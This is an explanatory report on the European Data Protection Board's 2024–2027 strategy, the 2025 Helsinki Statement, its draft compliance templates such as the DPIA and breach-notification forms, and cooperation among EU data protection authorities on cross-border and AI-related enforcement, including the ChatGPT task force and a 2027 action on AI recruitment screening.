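# The European Data Protection Board's Strategy 2024–2027, the Helsinki Statement and the Board's work on AI

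## The Board and its strategy for 2024–2027

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, or the Board) is an independent European Union body that brings together the regulators that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data. Its job is to get these regulators, the data protection authorities (DPAs), to apply the law in the same way. DPAs are national or regional bodies that can investigate, order changes and impose fines. The Board replaced the Article 29 Working Party, an older group of the same authorities, on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply.

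In April 2024 the Board adopted a strategy that sets its priorities until the end of 2027. In July 2025 it added the Helsinki Statement, in which it promised to make compliance easier for organisations. Both documents concern data protection in general, but they matter for AI because a company that trains a model on personal data, or enters such data into one, has to comply with the GDPR, and DPAs across Europe look to the Board for guidance on interpreting it.

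### Members and powers

Each EU country sends the head of one DPA to the Board, even if it has several. When Austria set up a second authority for its parliament at the start of 2025, the existing Austrian DPA kept the seat, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *97th Plenary meeting* (2024). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, also has a seat and provides the Board's secretariat in Brussels. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway apply the GDPR without being in the EU, and the EDPB's *Our members* page lists them as members who can neither vote nor stand for chair. The European Commission also takes part in meetings without a vote, according to *General information*, a page by the Polish DPA, UODO. Anu Talus chairs the Board, with two deputies, for a five-year term, according to the EDPB's *The European Data Protection Board* page.

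Most of the Board's publications are guidelines, which give its general reading of some part of the law. Guidelines are not law, so a company can disregard them, but it risks a DPA later applying the same reading to its case.

The Board addresses its opinions under Article 64 of the GDPR to the DPAs. Many are routine, because a DPA must send the Board drafts of certain measures before adopting them, such as its approval of a corporate group's internal rules for sending data abroad. Article 64(2) also lets any DPA, the Chair or the Commission ask for the Board's opinion on a question of general application, or on one with effects in more than one country. The Board has eight weeks to answer, or fourteen if the subject is complex. JD Supra's *From Consent or Pay to AI Oversight* counts eight Article 64(2) opinions in 2024. If a DPA does not follow an opinion, the matter can return to the Board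 for a binding decision.

The minutes of the EDPB's *92nd Plenary meeting* (2024) show a drawback of that deadline. The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg DPAs had asked whether users of large platforms give valid consent to advertising based on their behaviour when the only alternative is to pay a fee. A few DPAs thought there was too little time to reach a clear answer, and the Italian DPA wanted to postpone. The Board went ahead by 21 votes to 4, with 2 abstentions, and concluded that in most cases a choice only between consenting and paying will not produce valid consent.

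The Board also advises lawmakers, often jointly with the EDPS. In February 2026 the two adopted an opinion on the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's proposals to amend the EU's digital laws. Parliament and the member states can ignore this advice. The Board can issue binding decisions only under Article 65, which covers disputes between DPAs, and Article 66, which provides a faster procedure for urgent cases.

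### A cross-border case, step by step

If a woman in Vienna complains to the Austrian DPA about an app whose maker has its main EU establishment in Dublin, the Irish DPA becomes the lead authority and runs the case. The Austrian DPA stays involved as a "concerned" authority, as does the DPA of any other country where the company has an establishment or where the app substantially affects people. Under this arrangement, called the "one-stop shop", the company deals with one main regulator instead of 27.

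The Irish DPA investigates, shares what it finds and sends the others a draft decision. They have four weeks to lodge a "relevant and reasoned objection", which can concern whether the company broke the law or whether the proposed measures fit the breach. If nobody objects, the draft binds all of them. If one of them objects and the Irish DPA agrees, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two more weeks to object.

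If the Irish DPA rejects the objection, it must refer the case to the Board, which rules only on the points in dispute. The Board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, which it can extend by another month if the subject is complex. If it still has not decided, it has two more weeks to do so by a simple majority, with the Chair breaking any tie. The Irish DPA must then issue its final decision within a month, on the basis of the Board's ruling. The lead authority therefore issues any fine or order against the company, even where the Board has dictated part of its content.

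Lead authorities have sometimes objected to this. The Irish DPA, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, asked the EU's General Court to annul parts of three binding decisions from 2022. In April 2024 it told the Board's other members that it wanted clarity about the boundary between its powers and the Board's. The court dismissed the actions in January 2025 and accepted that the Board can require a lead authority to investigate further.

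### The four pillars

The members unanimously adopted the strategy at the same April meeting. The EDPB (2024) strategy is short and has four "pillars", each with three key actions. The English titles below come from the EDPB announcement of 18 April 2024.

Pillar 1, "Enhancing harmonisation and promoting compliance", is mostly about explaining the law. The Board has committed to writing practical guidance, with examples, on subjects such as children's data and legitimate interest (a ground for using personal data without consent if the use is necessary and people's interests do not outweigh it). It also plans to support certification schemes and codes of conduct, and produce factsheets and similar material for small businesses and people without legal training.

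Pillar 2, "Reinforcing a common enforcement culture and effective cooperation", covers the procedures behind the Vienna example. Its first key action continues the work of the Vienna Statement, a set of 2022 commitments on joint enforcement. The DPAs are to keep selecting "strategic cases", which get priority for cooperation. They are also to develop their shared investigation methods, pool of experts, staff exchanges and the Coordinated Enforcement Framework, a yearly action in which volunteering DPAs examine the same issue in parallel. The second key action commits the Board to keeping the one-stop shop running and to giving clear and lasting answers to every request for an opinion or binding decision. The third concerns a regulation on GDPR procedure that lawmakers were still considering at the time. The Board would comment on the drafts, prepare for the new rules and review its own working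 methods.

These promises have had different results. Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 26 November 2025, though it is hard to tell how much the Board's comments contributed. By October 2024, the Board had received no new proposals for strategic cases since its last call. The EDPB minutes show that some members defended the project as a key Vienna commitment, while others favoured suspending it. Some observed that DPAs now cooperate closely without it. The members agreed to keep the option open. Strategic cases appear in the Board's work programme for 2024–2025 but not in the one for 2026–2027.

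Pillar 3, "Safeguarding data protection in the developing digital and cross-regulatory landscape", is where the strategy deals with AI. The term "artificial intelligence" occurs six times in the whole text, twice in the introduction and four times here. Stripped of their general language, the key actions contain these commitments:

- The Board will issue guidance on how the GDPR fits together with other EU laws, in particular the AI Act (the 2024 regulation that sets safety, transparency and other duties for AI systems and models) and the laws on data sharing and online services.
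- It will keep monitoring and assessing new technologies, AI and digital identity among them, to promote a "human-centric" approach. Where necessary it will give guidance on their consequences for data protection, with extra attention to uses that carry significant risks or affect vulnerable groups such as children.
- It will cooperate with other regulators on questions that affect data protection: consumer and competition authorities, and those responsible for the AI Act and other digital laws.

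The strategy does not address generative AI, training data or when a developer may use personal data to build a model. In this pillar, it mentions binding decisions only for the Data Act, a separate law on access to data. The Board says it is ready to settle disputes about personal data under that law, but does not say the same about the AI Act.

Some of the vagueness is due to timing, because in April 2024 the AI Act still lacked the Council's final approval and most governments had not named the authorities that would enforce it. Six months later, the Portuguese DPA asked to add to the plenary agenda a survey of the DPAs with a role in enforcing the Act. Cooperation on platform regulation was more established, because the Board already sat on the High-Level Group for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the law on the largest platform companies. The European Commission describes the group as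 a place where data protection regulators meet their counterparts from telecoms, competition, consumer protection and media.

Pillar 4, "Contributing to the global dialogue on data protection", covers work beyond the EU. The Board promises to help its members share information and take part in international discussions, including those on new technologies. It wants closer cooperation with regulators elsewhere, including on enforcement, and further guidance on the legal tools for sending personal data abroad.

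### What changed from the previous strategy

Much of this carries over from the strategy for 2021–2023 (EDPB, 2020), which also had four pillars, three of them closely matching their successors. That strategy had already promised guidance on legitimate interest. The third pillar changed more. It used to be titled "A fundamental rights approach to new technologies", and its text began from human dignity, autonomy and liberty, with the prevention of discrimination as an example of what data protection is for.

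The Board was already planning work on AI before 2024. Its earlier strategy listed AI first among the technologies to assess, ahead of biometrics, profiling and advertising technology, and also promised work with consumer and competition regulators. The only digital laws it named were the GDPR and its sister directive on police data. By 2024 the EU had passed, or was about to pass, a series of other digital laws, each with its own authorities, and the Board's announcement calls the focus on this new framework a new aspect of the 2024–2027 strategy.

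The new wording therefore reflects a change in the Board's circumstances more than a change in its view of technology. In 2020 the Board could assess a technology's effect on people's rights under the GDPR alone. In 2024 it also had to consider who else would be regulating the same system, and to make sure that data protection kept its place among the newer rules. The 2024 strategy has no separate key action on building data protection into products from the start, which became part of a more general promise about new technologies. It also omits the phrase "fundamental rights", but the phrase returned a year later in the subtitle of the Helsinki Statement, so the omission is probably weak evidence of what the members believe.

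### From priorities to work

The Board carries out the strategy through two work programmes, which its members adopt in plenary. The EDPB (2024) work programme for 2024–2025 dates from 8 October 2024, almost six months after the strategy. The EDPB (2026) work programme for 2026–2027 followed on 11 February 2026. Both keep the four pillars but split them into sixteen key actions instead of the strategy's twelve. Under these actions, they list the guidelines, opinions and other documents the Board intends to produce. An asterisk marks guidelines that already exist as a draft for public consultation.

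Each programme also has an internal version, which the Board does not publish. The minutes of the February plenary (EDPB, 2026) show that members could not yet agree on which items to select and prioritise in that version, and postponed the discussion. They adopted the public list the same day, with 24 votes in favour and 1 against.

Before an item on the list can become a finished text, the plenary has to give one of the Board's expert subgroups a mandate, and a DPA has to volunteer to lead the drafting. At the meeting that adopted the strategy, the members considered a request to start guidelines on collecting online data to train AI. According to the EDPB minutes, several DPAs offered to help but none offered to lead, so the members postponed the mandate until one did. Once a draft exists, the plenary votes on it, usually opens a public consultation and votes again on the final version.

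Neither the strategy nor the public programmes set a date for any set of guidelines, which can take years to complete. The Board promised guidance on legitimate interest in December 2020, adopted a draft in October 2024 and still listed the final version as work to be done in February 2026. Eight of the nine guidance items under pillar 1 in the first programme reappear in the second, though two of those eight had reached the consultation stage.

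The strategy also has no budget and no measure of success, such as a target for the length of cross-border cases. The Board commits only to reporting on progress in its annual report. The EDPB summary of the 2024 report lists the strategy's adoption among the year's milestones. The Board could not promise money, because its funds are part of the EDPS budget and the EU's budgetary authorities decide on them. Those authorities granted the secretariat five additional permanent posts for 2026. The DPAs do most of the work and depend on national funding. At the February 2026 plenary, several of them said they had too few resources and were receiving a rising number of complaints, some of them written by AI.

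The strategy creates no duties for companies. AI developers can learn from it which questions the Board plans to take up, but their obligations come from the GDPR and from the decisions of DPAs and courts.

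## The Helsinki Statement and its promise of easier compliance

In July 2025, a little over a year into the strategy, the Board's members held a two-day high-level meeting in Helsinki and agreed on ways to make the GDPR easier to follow. They adopted a two-page document, the EDPB's *The Helsinki Statement on enhanced clarity, support and engagement* (2025), on 2 July, and the Board published it the next day. Its subtitle, "A fundamental rights approach to innovation and competitiveness", reflects the politics around it.

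The EU was looking for ways to simplify its digital rules, and within five months of the statement the Commission proposed amending the GDPR itself in the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Board could only help organisations meet their existing duties, and its members aimed this help mainly at micro, small and medium organisations.

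### What the members promised

The first group of commitments concerns dialogue. The Board would approach organisations early to find out where they need help, let them point out inconsistencies, and publish the main outcomes of its public consultations. It would also change its working methods to produce timely, short and practical guidance.

The members' most concrete promises were ready-to-use templates that build on what DPAs already offer nationally, a common form for reporting data breaches, and checklists, how-to guides and FAQs.

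To make the DPAs more consistent, the members promised to keep aligning national guidance with the Board's and to check whether existing guidelines work. They would collect DPAs' positions and court judgments on priority issues in publications similar to case-law reports. They would also develop common methods and joint actions, including for cases outside the one-stop shop. When a strategic cross-border question comes up, the DPAs are to give priority to preparing an EU position, so that they do not have to reconcile national ones afterwards.

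The Board would write more joint guidelines with other regulators, cooperate with them regularly, including on problems that come up in concrete cases, and invite them to relevant meetings. None of the commitments in the four groups has a deadline.

The statement does not mention AI or the AI Act, but several of its commitments apply to AI. A chatbot can launch in every EU country on the same day, which makes it an obvious candidate for an early EU position. If its developer has no establishment in the EU, the one-stop shop does not apply and each DPA can act on its own, so common methods matter more. Joint guidelines can cover the overlap between the GDPR and the AI Act. For ordinary companies, the templates may matter most, because a firm that buys an AI product often has to document what the product does with personal data.

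### Five templates, none of them final

The Board had already decided on templates for breach notifications and data protection impact assessments (DPIAs, the written risk analyses that the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of personal data). In November 2025 it asked organisations which other templates they wanted, in a consultation called *Help make GDPR compliance easy for organisations*. The report on the answers, EDPB (2026), counts 71 contributions from the EU and the wider European Economic Area and 11 from elsewhere. The most popular requests included four of the five templates in the table below. They also included templates for transfer impact assessments, which analyse the risks of sending data abroad, and for contracts with companies that process data on an organisation's behalf.

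In February 2026 the Board added three templates to its plans, as it announced in *Making GDPR compliance easier through new initiatives*. When the members reviewed the statement in Dublin that July, two of the five templates existed as drafts. None appears to have become final by early December, and the headline results of the Board's November plenary did not include any. The other three have no published text, so this report bases its description of them on the GDPR and the Board's guidelines.

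| Template | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notification | What happened to the data, whom it affects, the likely consequences and the response | Draft; consultation closed on 5 August 2026 |
| DPIA | The planned use of data, its legal basis, the risks, the safeguards and the decision | Draft; consultation closed on 9 June 2026 |
| Legitimate interest assessment | The interest, the need for the data and the balance against people's rights | Planned |
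| Record of processing | Which data an organisation uses, for what purpose, who receives it and for how long | Planned |
| Privacy notice | What an organisation tells people about the use of their data | Planned |

An organisation that loses or leaks personal data normally has 72 hours to notify its DPA. The EDPB's draft *Template for personal data breach notification* offers ready-made answers to choose from and guidance on filling in the fields. The Board expects this to save time and money, particularly for smaller organisations without legal staff or a data protection officer (DPO), who advises an organisation on the GDPR. The template is mainly meant for DPAs to build into an IT tool that collects some information only when necessary. The Board left the timetable for this until after the consultation.

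DLA Piper's *EDPB common template for breach notifications* (2026) questions how well the form would fit with the Digital Omnibus. Under that proposal, a company would satisfy several laws by reporting an incident once, through a single EU portal with its own common form. The Board's members had foreseen something similar, since the Helsinki Statement presents their form as support for a possible European solution. The Board's form could become the GDPR part of the portal, or it could be redundant soon after the DPAs introduce it.

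The legitimate interest template can now build on the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), which the Board adopted in final form on 10 November. A company has to show that its interest is lawful, clearly stated and real, and that it could not reasonably achieve the same result as well by less intrusive means. It then has to weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, considering their reasonable expectations and any safeguards. The Board admits that this is "not a straightforward exercise". A template can put the questions in order, but it is less clear how it would make them quicker to answer.

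The Board did finish one template in 2026, though it was for regulators. On 2 December, after a twelve-week consultation, it published the final version of its *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements*, for agreements between DPAs and authorities in other fields.

### How a small firm would fill in the DPIA template

Suppose a recruitment agency with 20 employees wants to buy an AI tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The agency opens the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) and the accompanying EDPB *Explainer* (2026).

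The agency first enters itself as the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) and the vendor as its processor. It also lists the vendor's suppliers, which may include a cloud host and the developer of the underlying model. It gives a launch date and ticks its reasons for doing a DPIA. "Evaluation or scoring" applies, and the innovative use of technology probably does too.

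Then it describes the data: names, work histories and perhaps a mention of a disability, which counts as health data and needs an extra justification. It states the purpose and any secondary use, which could be awkward if the vendor wants to train its model on the CVs. It traces the data from collection to deletion and lists the assets involved, such as the "APIs and models" the explainer gives as examples.

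Next, the agency chooses a legal basis for each purpose. If it relies on legitimate interest, it has to do the balancing test in the form or refer to one done elsewhere. It justifies how long it keeps each item, sets standards for data quality and lists its safeguards, marking each as planned, partially implemented or implemented. To fill in the row on people's right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, the agency has to work out whether its recruiters review the ranking or simply accept it.

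In the part on necessity and proportionality, the agency lists risks that exist even if the tool works as designed, such as a lower ranking for everyone with a career gap. It needs evidence that the tool works and that no less intrusive method, such as letting recruiters read the CVs themselves, would do. A later part covers things going wrong, such as a leak or an attack. The agency rates the likelihood and severity of every risk, adds safeguards where a risk is too high, and rates it again.

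It then records the advice of its DPO, if it has one, and the views of applicants, or its reasons for not asking them. The form ends with four possible decisions: drop the tool, consult the DPA, go ahead, or go ahead once certain conditions are met.

The agency has to make nearly all the judgements itself. The Board lets it use any risk method, so two firms could rate the same tool differently. The form gives no way to decide whether the agency's interest outweighs the applicants', or how often the tool may rank a good candidate too low before the risk becomes unacceptable. The vendor may hold much of the evidence about such errors. Low ratings do not protect a firm from a fine. According to Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, FC Barcelona was fined under the GDPR's article on DPIAs although its assessment had rated 14 of 17 risks as low.

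The form also has no section on AI. The Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from DPD en xarxa, has one section for describing and analysing the AI system and another on whether using data to train AI is lawful. The 64-page template combines the DPIA with a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the AI Act requires from some organisations that use high-risk systems. If the agency uses the Board's shorter form, it has to think of the AI questions itself and check its duties under the AI Act separately.

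### Reporting back on consultations

The Board has started to keep its promise to publish the outcomes of consultations. Besides the report on templates, it published one in September 2026 on the consultation about its guidelines on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries and platforms. The report covers 33 contributions, 18 of them from business associations (12) and companies (6). Five came from non-governmental organisations, four from public authorities, four from academic institutions, one from a professional association and one from an individual.

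The Board summarises the praise and the criticism, then lists what it changed and what it did not. For example, it accepted that a platform may have a legal basis outside the DSA for storing a user's age range. It uses phrases such as "several respondents" rather than counting how many held each view. Many respondents came from business, so a reader might want to know whether a complaint had wide support. To find out, they would have to go through the individual contributions, which the Board also publishes.

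Some respondents cited the Helsinki Statement when they called for closer cooperation with the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators for the DSA. Several complained that the Board had cooperated with it too little. The Board answered that the two bodies had met, and named the passages on recommender systems that it had added as a result. Respondents waited more than ten months for this answer, from the close of the consultation on 31 October 2025 to the adoption of the EDPB's final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026.

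The Board has also launched what an EDPB headline calls a "dedicated form" to support GDPR consistency. This looks like the promised channel for reporting inconsistencies.

### Reactions and results

On the day of publication, MLex's *European SMEs get plan for more practical approach to EU data protection* (2025) described the Helsinki Statement as a more practical and cooperative approach to enforcement for small and medium-sized companies. That goes further than the statement itself, in which the Board's members promise more uniform enforcement but don't mention leniency.

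Business groups wanted the tools to be optional. The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2025) asked for adaptable templates, including one for legitimate interest assessments, and for an explicit assurance that companies would not break the rules merely by not using them. The Board has put the legitimate interest template on its list, but it has been less clear about whether using its templates is voluntary. In the explainer, it presents the DPIA template as one way to record results. But according to the EDPB consultation page, every DPA will adopt the final version, either as its only template or as a "meta-template" with which national templates must be compatible.

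Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* therefore warned that the template might become mandatory. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* emphasised that the template provides a baseline that all DPAs should readily accept. This is probably its most valuable feature for a company active in several countries.

The confederation of data protection officers, CEDPO (2026), welcomed a common structure but argued that a DPIA's value depends less on the form than on the analysis behind it. It asked the Board to separate the draft's core fields from those that only complex cases need. It also expected business teams to find it redundant to divide risks by design from risks from failures. On AI, it proposed a short prompt on matters such as bias, human oversight and explainability, with a cross-reference to any AI Act paperwork so that firms need not write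 it twice.

Practitioners quoted in PPC Land's *EDPB's first ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more* were also divided, and some found it "mind boggling" that the Board had taken almost eight years to produce the template. The lawyer Peter Craddock objected that the template suggests a DPIA is compulsory if a single risk criterion applies, when the 2017 guidelines call for two or more. He also said that it lists the GDPR's principles without explaining what they mean in practice. The Board has not yet published a reply to these comments on the draft.

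Privacy campaigners have been more concerned with the Digital Omnibus. In September 2026, *Απλοποίηση για ποιον;* ("Simplification for whom?"), an open letter from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ (2026), urged member states not to sacrifice the GDPR's safeguards. The responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, maintains that simplification does not mean deregulation, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026). The campaigners' focus makes sense, because amending the GDPR could reduce people's rights, which a template leaves unchanged.

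There is no evidence yet that the tools have reduced anyone's burden. The Board has only forecast the savings from the breach form, and there seem to be no figures on how long a notification or a DPIA takes with or without the new forms. The Board encourages organisations to try the DPIA draft, which is already available, but most have their own template, and switching could mean more work at first.

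## Cooperation between authorities in enforcement

The Helsinki Statement's promise of more uniform enforcement builds on an agreement the Board's members reached three years earlier. They met for two days in Vienna and on 28 April 2022 adopted the EDPB's *Statement on enforcement cooperation* (2022), known as the Vienna Statement. Pillar 2 of the strategy continues this work.

### Strategic cases

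The journalist Hodge wrote in July 2022 that DPAs had recognised for some time that complex cross-border cases against large technology companies took too long. In Vienna, the Board's members agreed to draw up an action plan with a fixed timeline for each "strategic case", under the direction of the lead authority. They would share information early to settle disagreements informally, and small groups of DPAs could investigate together.

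The Board adopted its selection criteria that July and chose the first pilot cases (EDPB, 2022). Any DPA can propose a case. According to Digital Policy Alert, the criteria include large numbers of affected people or complaints in several countries, high risk, a structural or recurring problem, and overlap with other areas of law.

A popular chatbot could meet all of these criteria, but DPAs had stopped proposing cases by late 2024. One reason may be that selection gives a case more attention without changing anyone's powers. The lead authority still runs the case, and the Vienna Statement sets no penalty for missing the timeline.

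Other parts of the statement have lasted better. The members promised to use Article 64(2) opinions more often, and these remain a regular part of the Board's work. They also promised to list the differences in national procedure that EU law could remove, and lawmakers have since passed a regulation on the subject.

### Borrowing experts

A DPA with few technical staff may struggle to examine an AI system. The Board hires outside specialists through its Support Pool of Experts to help DPAs and to build tools they can share. The pool's first call for candidates, in February 2022, drew more than 900 applications and produced a reserve list of over 600 people, according to the EDPB's *Support Pool of Experts (SPE) Programme* page. The fields of those listed include AI, cryptography, digital forensics and technology law.

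For each project, the Board drafts a description of the work, the participating DPAs comment on it, and a panel that includes the Chair and her deputies approves it. The Board then contacts the best-qualified person on the list and moves to the next if that person is unavailable.

The Board aims for about ten projects a year, but it launched only 22 between July 2022 and roughly the end of 2025, with 20 experts in total. Several concerned AI, including reports on the privacy risks of large language models and on auditing AI. Haie explains that the auditing project was meant to develop and pilot tools to assess whether AI systems comply with the GDPR. The pool also produced free software for inspecting websites, and DPA staff have attended yearly "bootcamps", one of them on AI auditing. Because the Board keeps some projects confidential, it is hard to tell how often this help has affected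 a case.

### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek

The Board's members can also set up a task force when several DPAs are investigating the same company or service. They created one on ChatGPT in April 2023, after the Italian DPA raised serious concerns about the chatbot. Its developer, OpenAI, had no establishment in the EU until 15 February 2024, so DPAs could open their own investigations. The task force gave them a common list of questions for the company, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*.

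The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) followed on 23 May 2024. It contains several views that matter for any developer of a chatbot:

- OpenAI cannot excuse a breach by arguing that compliance is technically impossible, or pass its own duties on to users.
- A developer has to warn users that the text may be biased or made up. OpenAI's warnings help with transparency but do not satisfy the GDPR's separate requirement that personal data be accurate, as Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reported.
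- People must be able to exercise their rights easily. The DPAs noted that OpenAI suggests erasure when it cannot correct a false statement about someone.

These views were preliminary and, as the EDPB (2024) made clear on publication, did not bind any DPA in its own investigation. By then the Irish DPA was expected to take the lead on OpenAI, because the company had opened an office in Dublin. The task force's document took 13 months and settled none of the DPAs' cases. The wait may have slowed some of them down. According to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, several DPAs were reportedly waiting for the task force's recommendations.

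The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek led the Board to widen the task force. On 30 January 2025 the Italian DPA ordered the companies behind it to limit their use of Italian users' data. Twelve days later the members extended the task force to AI enforcement in general and chose it as the forum for coordinating on DeepSeek, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025). Several other DPAs had already taken action, a Board spokesperson said in The Star's *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says* (2025).

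At the same meeting the members decided to create a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive matters. It would coordinate the DPAs without limiting their power to act alone. A DPA could still issue a fast national order like Italy's, but a chatbot could then face restrictions in one country and not in a neighbouring one. The wider task force does not seem to have published any findings yet.

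### How a coordinated action runs

Task forces usually respond to a particular problem, while the Coordinated Enforcement Framework (CEF) covers issues that the DPAs choose in advance. Its rules, which the EDPB (2020) adopted in October 2020, set out a yearly cycle. The Board picks a topic, and the DPAs that want to take part agree on a method. Each decides which organisations to contact in its own country, and whether to ask for information or open formal investigations. The DPAs then compare their findings, and the Board publishes a joint report with recommendations.

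The Board designed these actions to avoid the one-stop shop, which would have left a few lead authorities with most of the work. If a DPA finds that an organisation's use of data crosses borders, the normal cross-border procedure applies. The CEF is therefore better suited to finding common problems than to acting against the largest technology companies.

The 2025 action concerned the right to have personal data erased. According to the EDPB's report *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 32 DPAs took part. Nine opened or continued formal investigations, and 23 started with fact-finding. They contacted 7,943 organisations and received answers from 764, including 431 public bodies.

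Almost two thirds of the DPAs rated compliance as "average". Seventeen found organisations with no procedure for erasure requests, or with an incomplete or rarely reviewed one. Other recurring problems were:

- poor staff training
- too little information for the public
- confusion about when an organisation may refuse a request
- unclear retention periods
- data left in back-ups
- weak anonymisation used in place of deletion

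Some organisations thought that letting people delete an account was enough, even if they kept the data. One assumed that personal data in emails did not count.

The average rating should be treated with some caution. Some DPAs allowed anonymous answers, and not all DPAs asked for supporting documents. Four of the five DPAs that contacted the most organisations had response rates between 0.6% and 14%, and one possible reason is that organisations feared an investigation. Most organisations that answered had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so many were describing how they would handle one.

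The fines in the report predate the action. They include a €6,000 fine in the Netherlands for a company that ignored removal requests and a €75,000 fine in Finland for a parking enforcement company. A court reduced the Finnish fine to €70,000. Some of the formal investigations were still under way when the Board adopted the report in February 2026.

### The 2027 action on recruitment

In the 2026 action, 25 DPAs are examining whether organisations tell people what they do with their data. The DPA of the German state of Brandenburg has focused on recruitment agencies, according to the list of national announcements in the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026).

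In November 2026 the Board chose recruitment as the subject of its 2027 action. According to the EDPB announcement, the action will cover automated decisions about job applicants, including those made with AI screening tools, and will check compliance with two rights. One is the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. The other is the related right of access, which lets applicants ask whether such a decision was made and obtain meaningful information about the logic behind it.

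A DPA might contact an organisation like the small recruitment agency with the CV-ranking tool. If the agency's recruiters read every CV and often depart from the ranking, the decision is probably not solely automated. If they reject everyone below the top 20 without looking, it is hard to say they are involved in the decision. The agency would also be in a difficult position if an applicant asked why she was rejected and the vendor had never explained how the tool works.

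A questionnaire may not be enough to find this out, because an agency can make its human review sound better than it is in practice. DPAs would learn more from records of how often recruiters overrule the tool, or from testing it themselves. It is not known how many will do so. Participation is voluntary, and DPAs were still due to sign up in the weeks after the announcement. The action will start during 2027.

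### New rules for cross-border cases

The main change for cross-border complaints is Regulation (EU) 2025/2518. According to an article on Mondaq, it entered into force on 1 January 2026 but applies only from 2 April 2027, to enforcement actions opened after that date. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) expects it to change cross-border enforcement fundamentally.

If the woman in Vienna complains about the Dublin app after that date, the Austrian DPA will check whether her complaint is admissible under criteria that are the same in every country. If she only wanted a copy of her data and the company has since sent it, a DPA can close the case early without involving the others, unless she objects. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* describes this as a way to speed up uncontested cases.

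If the case continues, the Irish DPA must send the other authorities a summary of the key issues, which should bring out disagreements before it writes a decision. Both the woman and the company have a right to see preliminary findings and to be heard, as eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints* explains. A normal investigation should take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more if it is particularly complex. Straightforward cases can follow a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit.

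Article 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) applies these limits to the draft decision. Objections from other DPAs and any dispute before the Board come afterwards and can add several months. A contested case against a large company could therefore still take more than two and a half years.

The regulation will have little time to affect the current strategy's results, because a 15-month limit that starts in April 2027 runs out in July 2028, six months after the strategy ends. In the meantime, the Board has to revise its guidance. Its work programme includes updated guidelines on the one-stop shop and new ones on resolving complaints early, helping other DPAs and using the urgency procedure.

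### When to impose a fine

A faster procedure would not by itself make the results more alike. One DPA may issue a reprimand for something that another would punish with a fine. In September 2026 the Board adopted draft guidelines on this choice, to replace older ones from the Article 29 Working Party. According to the EDPB announcement, a DPA should go through five steps:

1. Check whether the GDPR or national law allows a fine for the infringement.
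2. Check whether the organisation under investigation is the one bound by the rule, as controller or as processor.
3. Establish whether it acted intentionally or negligently. Without either, there can be no fine.
4. Weigh the aggravating and mitigating factors. A minor infringement will generally lead to no fine, and possibly a reprimand. For anything more serious, there is a strong presumption in favour of a fine.
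5. Decide whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and whether the case gives a reason to depart from the standard approach.

Much depends on which breaches count as minor, because a minor breach reverses the presumption. The Board gives 14 practical examples, but two DPAs could still classify the same breach differently, and the last step gives them further discretion. Outcomes can also differ because some countries do not let their DPA fine certain public bodies. Separate guidelines cover the amount of a fine. The consultation on the draft closed on 13 November 2026.

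### Dublin: more complaints and too few staff

When the members met in Dublin on 16 and 17 July 2026, they were concerned about their capacity for this work. According to the EDPB (2026) announcement, the strain that several DPAs had described in February now affected all DPAs and limited their ability to carry out their tasks. Complaints were becoming more numerous and more complex, partly because of the growing use of AI.

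The members discussed pooling their staff and other resources. In the app case, the Austrian DPA could lend staff to the Irish DPA, which would otherwise have to handle a complaint from Vienna with its own people. The members also want to use more joint operations, in which DPAs investigate or enforce together, and will hold workshops on enforcement procedures. The GDPR has allowed joint operations since 2018, and the members had already promised in Vienna to make them easier. Pooling may help the DPAs with the heaviest cross-border caseloads, but it adds no staff overall. The EU's budgetary authorities refused the Board's request to reinforce its own secretariat for 2025, before granting new posts for 2026.

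The members' main request to the Commission was that it propose a clear legal basis for authorities with different responsibilities to share information relevant to enforcement, including confidential information. For example, a DPA that investigates how a social network profiles teenagers may hold internal documents that a DSA regulator needs for its own case. If the law does not clearly allow the DPA to pass them on, both authorities may have to ask for the same evidence, or one may decide without it. Talus said that "practical challenges" had arisen under the DSA and the DMA (Figueiredo, 2026, *EU cross-regulatory info-sharing lacks clear legal basis, EDPB says*). The Board's template for cooperation agreements can help authorities organise their contacts, but an agreement is unlikely to give them a power that legislation does not.

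### Is enforcement getting faster?

In Dublin, the Board also recalled "significant progress on cross-border enforcement" and cited the Commission's second report on the GDPR in support. Its announcement includes no figures on how long cases take or how they end.

By early 2026, the Board's register contained more than 500 final one-stop-shop decisions on the right to erasure, the most common subject. DPAs do therefore finish cross-border cases, but the total does not show how quickly, or how many people got what they asked for. A DPA may close a case without a penalty once the company complies, and the Irish DPA reported that it resolved most of its erasure complaints through amicable settlements. These outcomes can be good for the person who complained, but they are little evidence of how the system copes with a company that contests the case.

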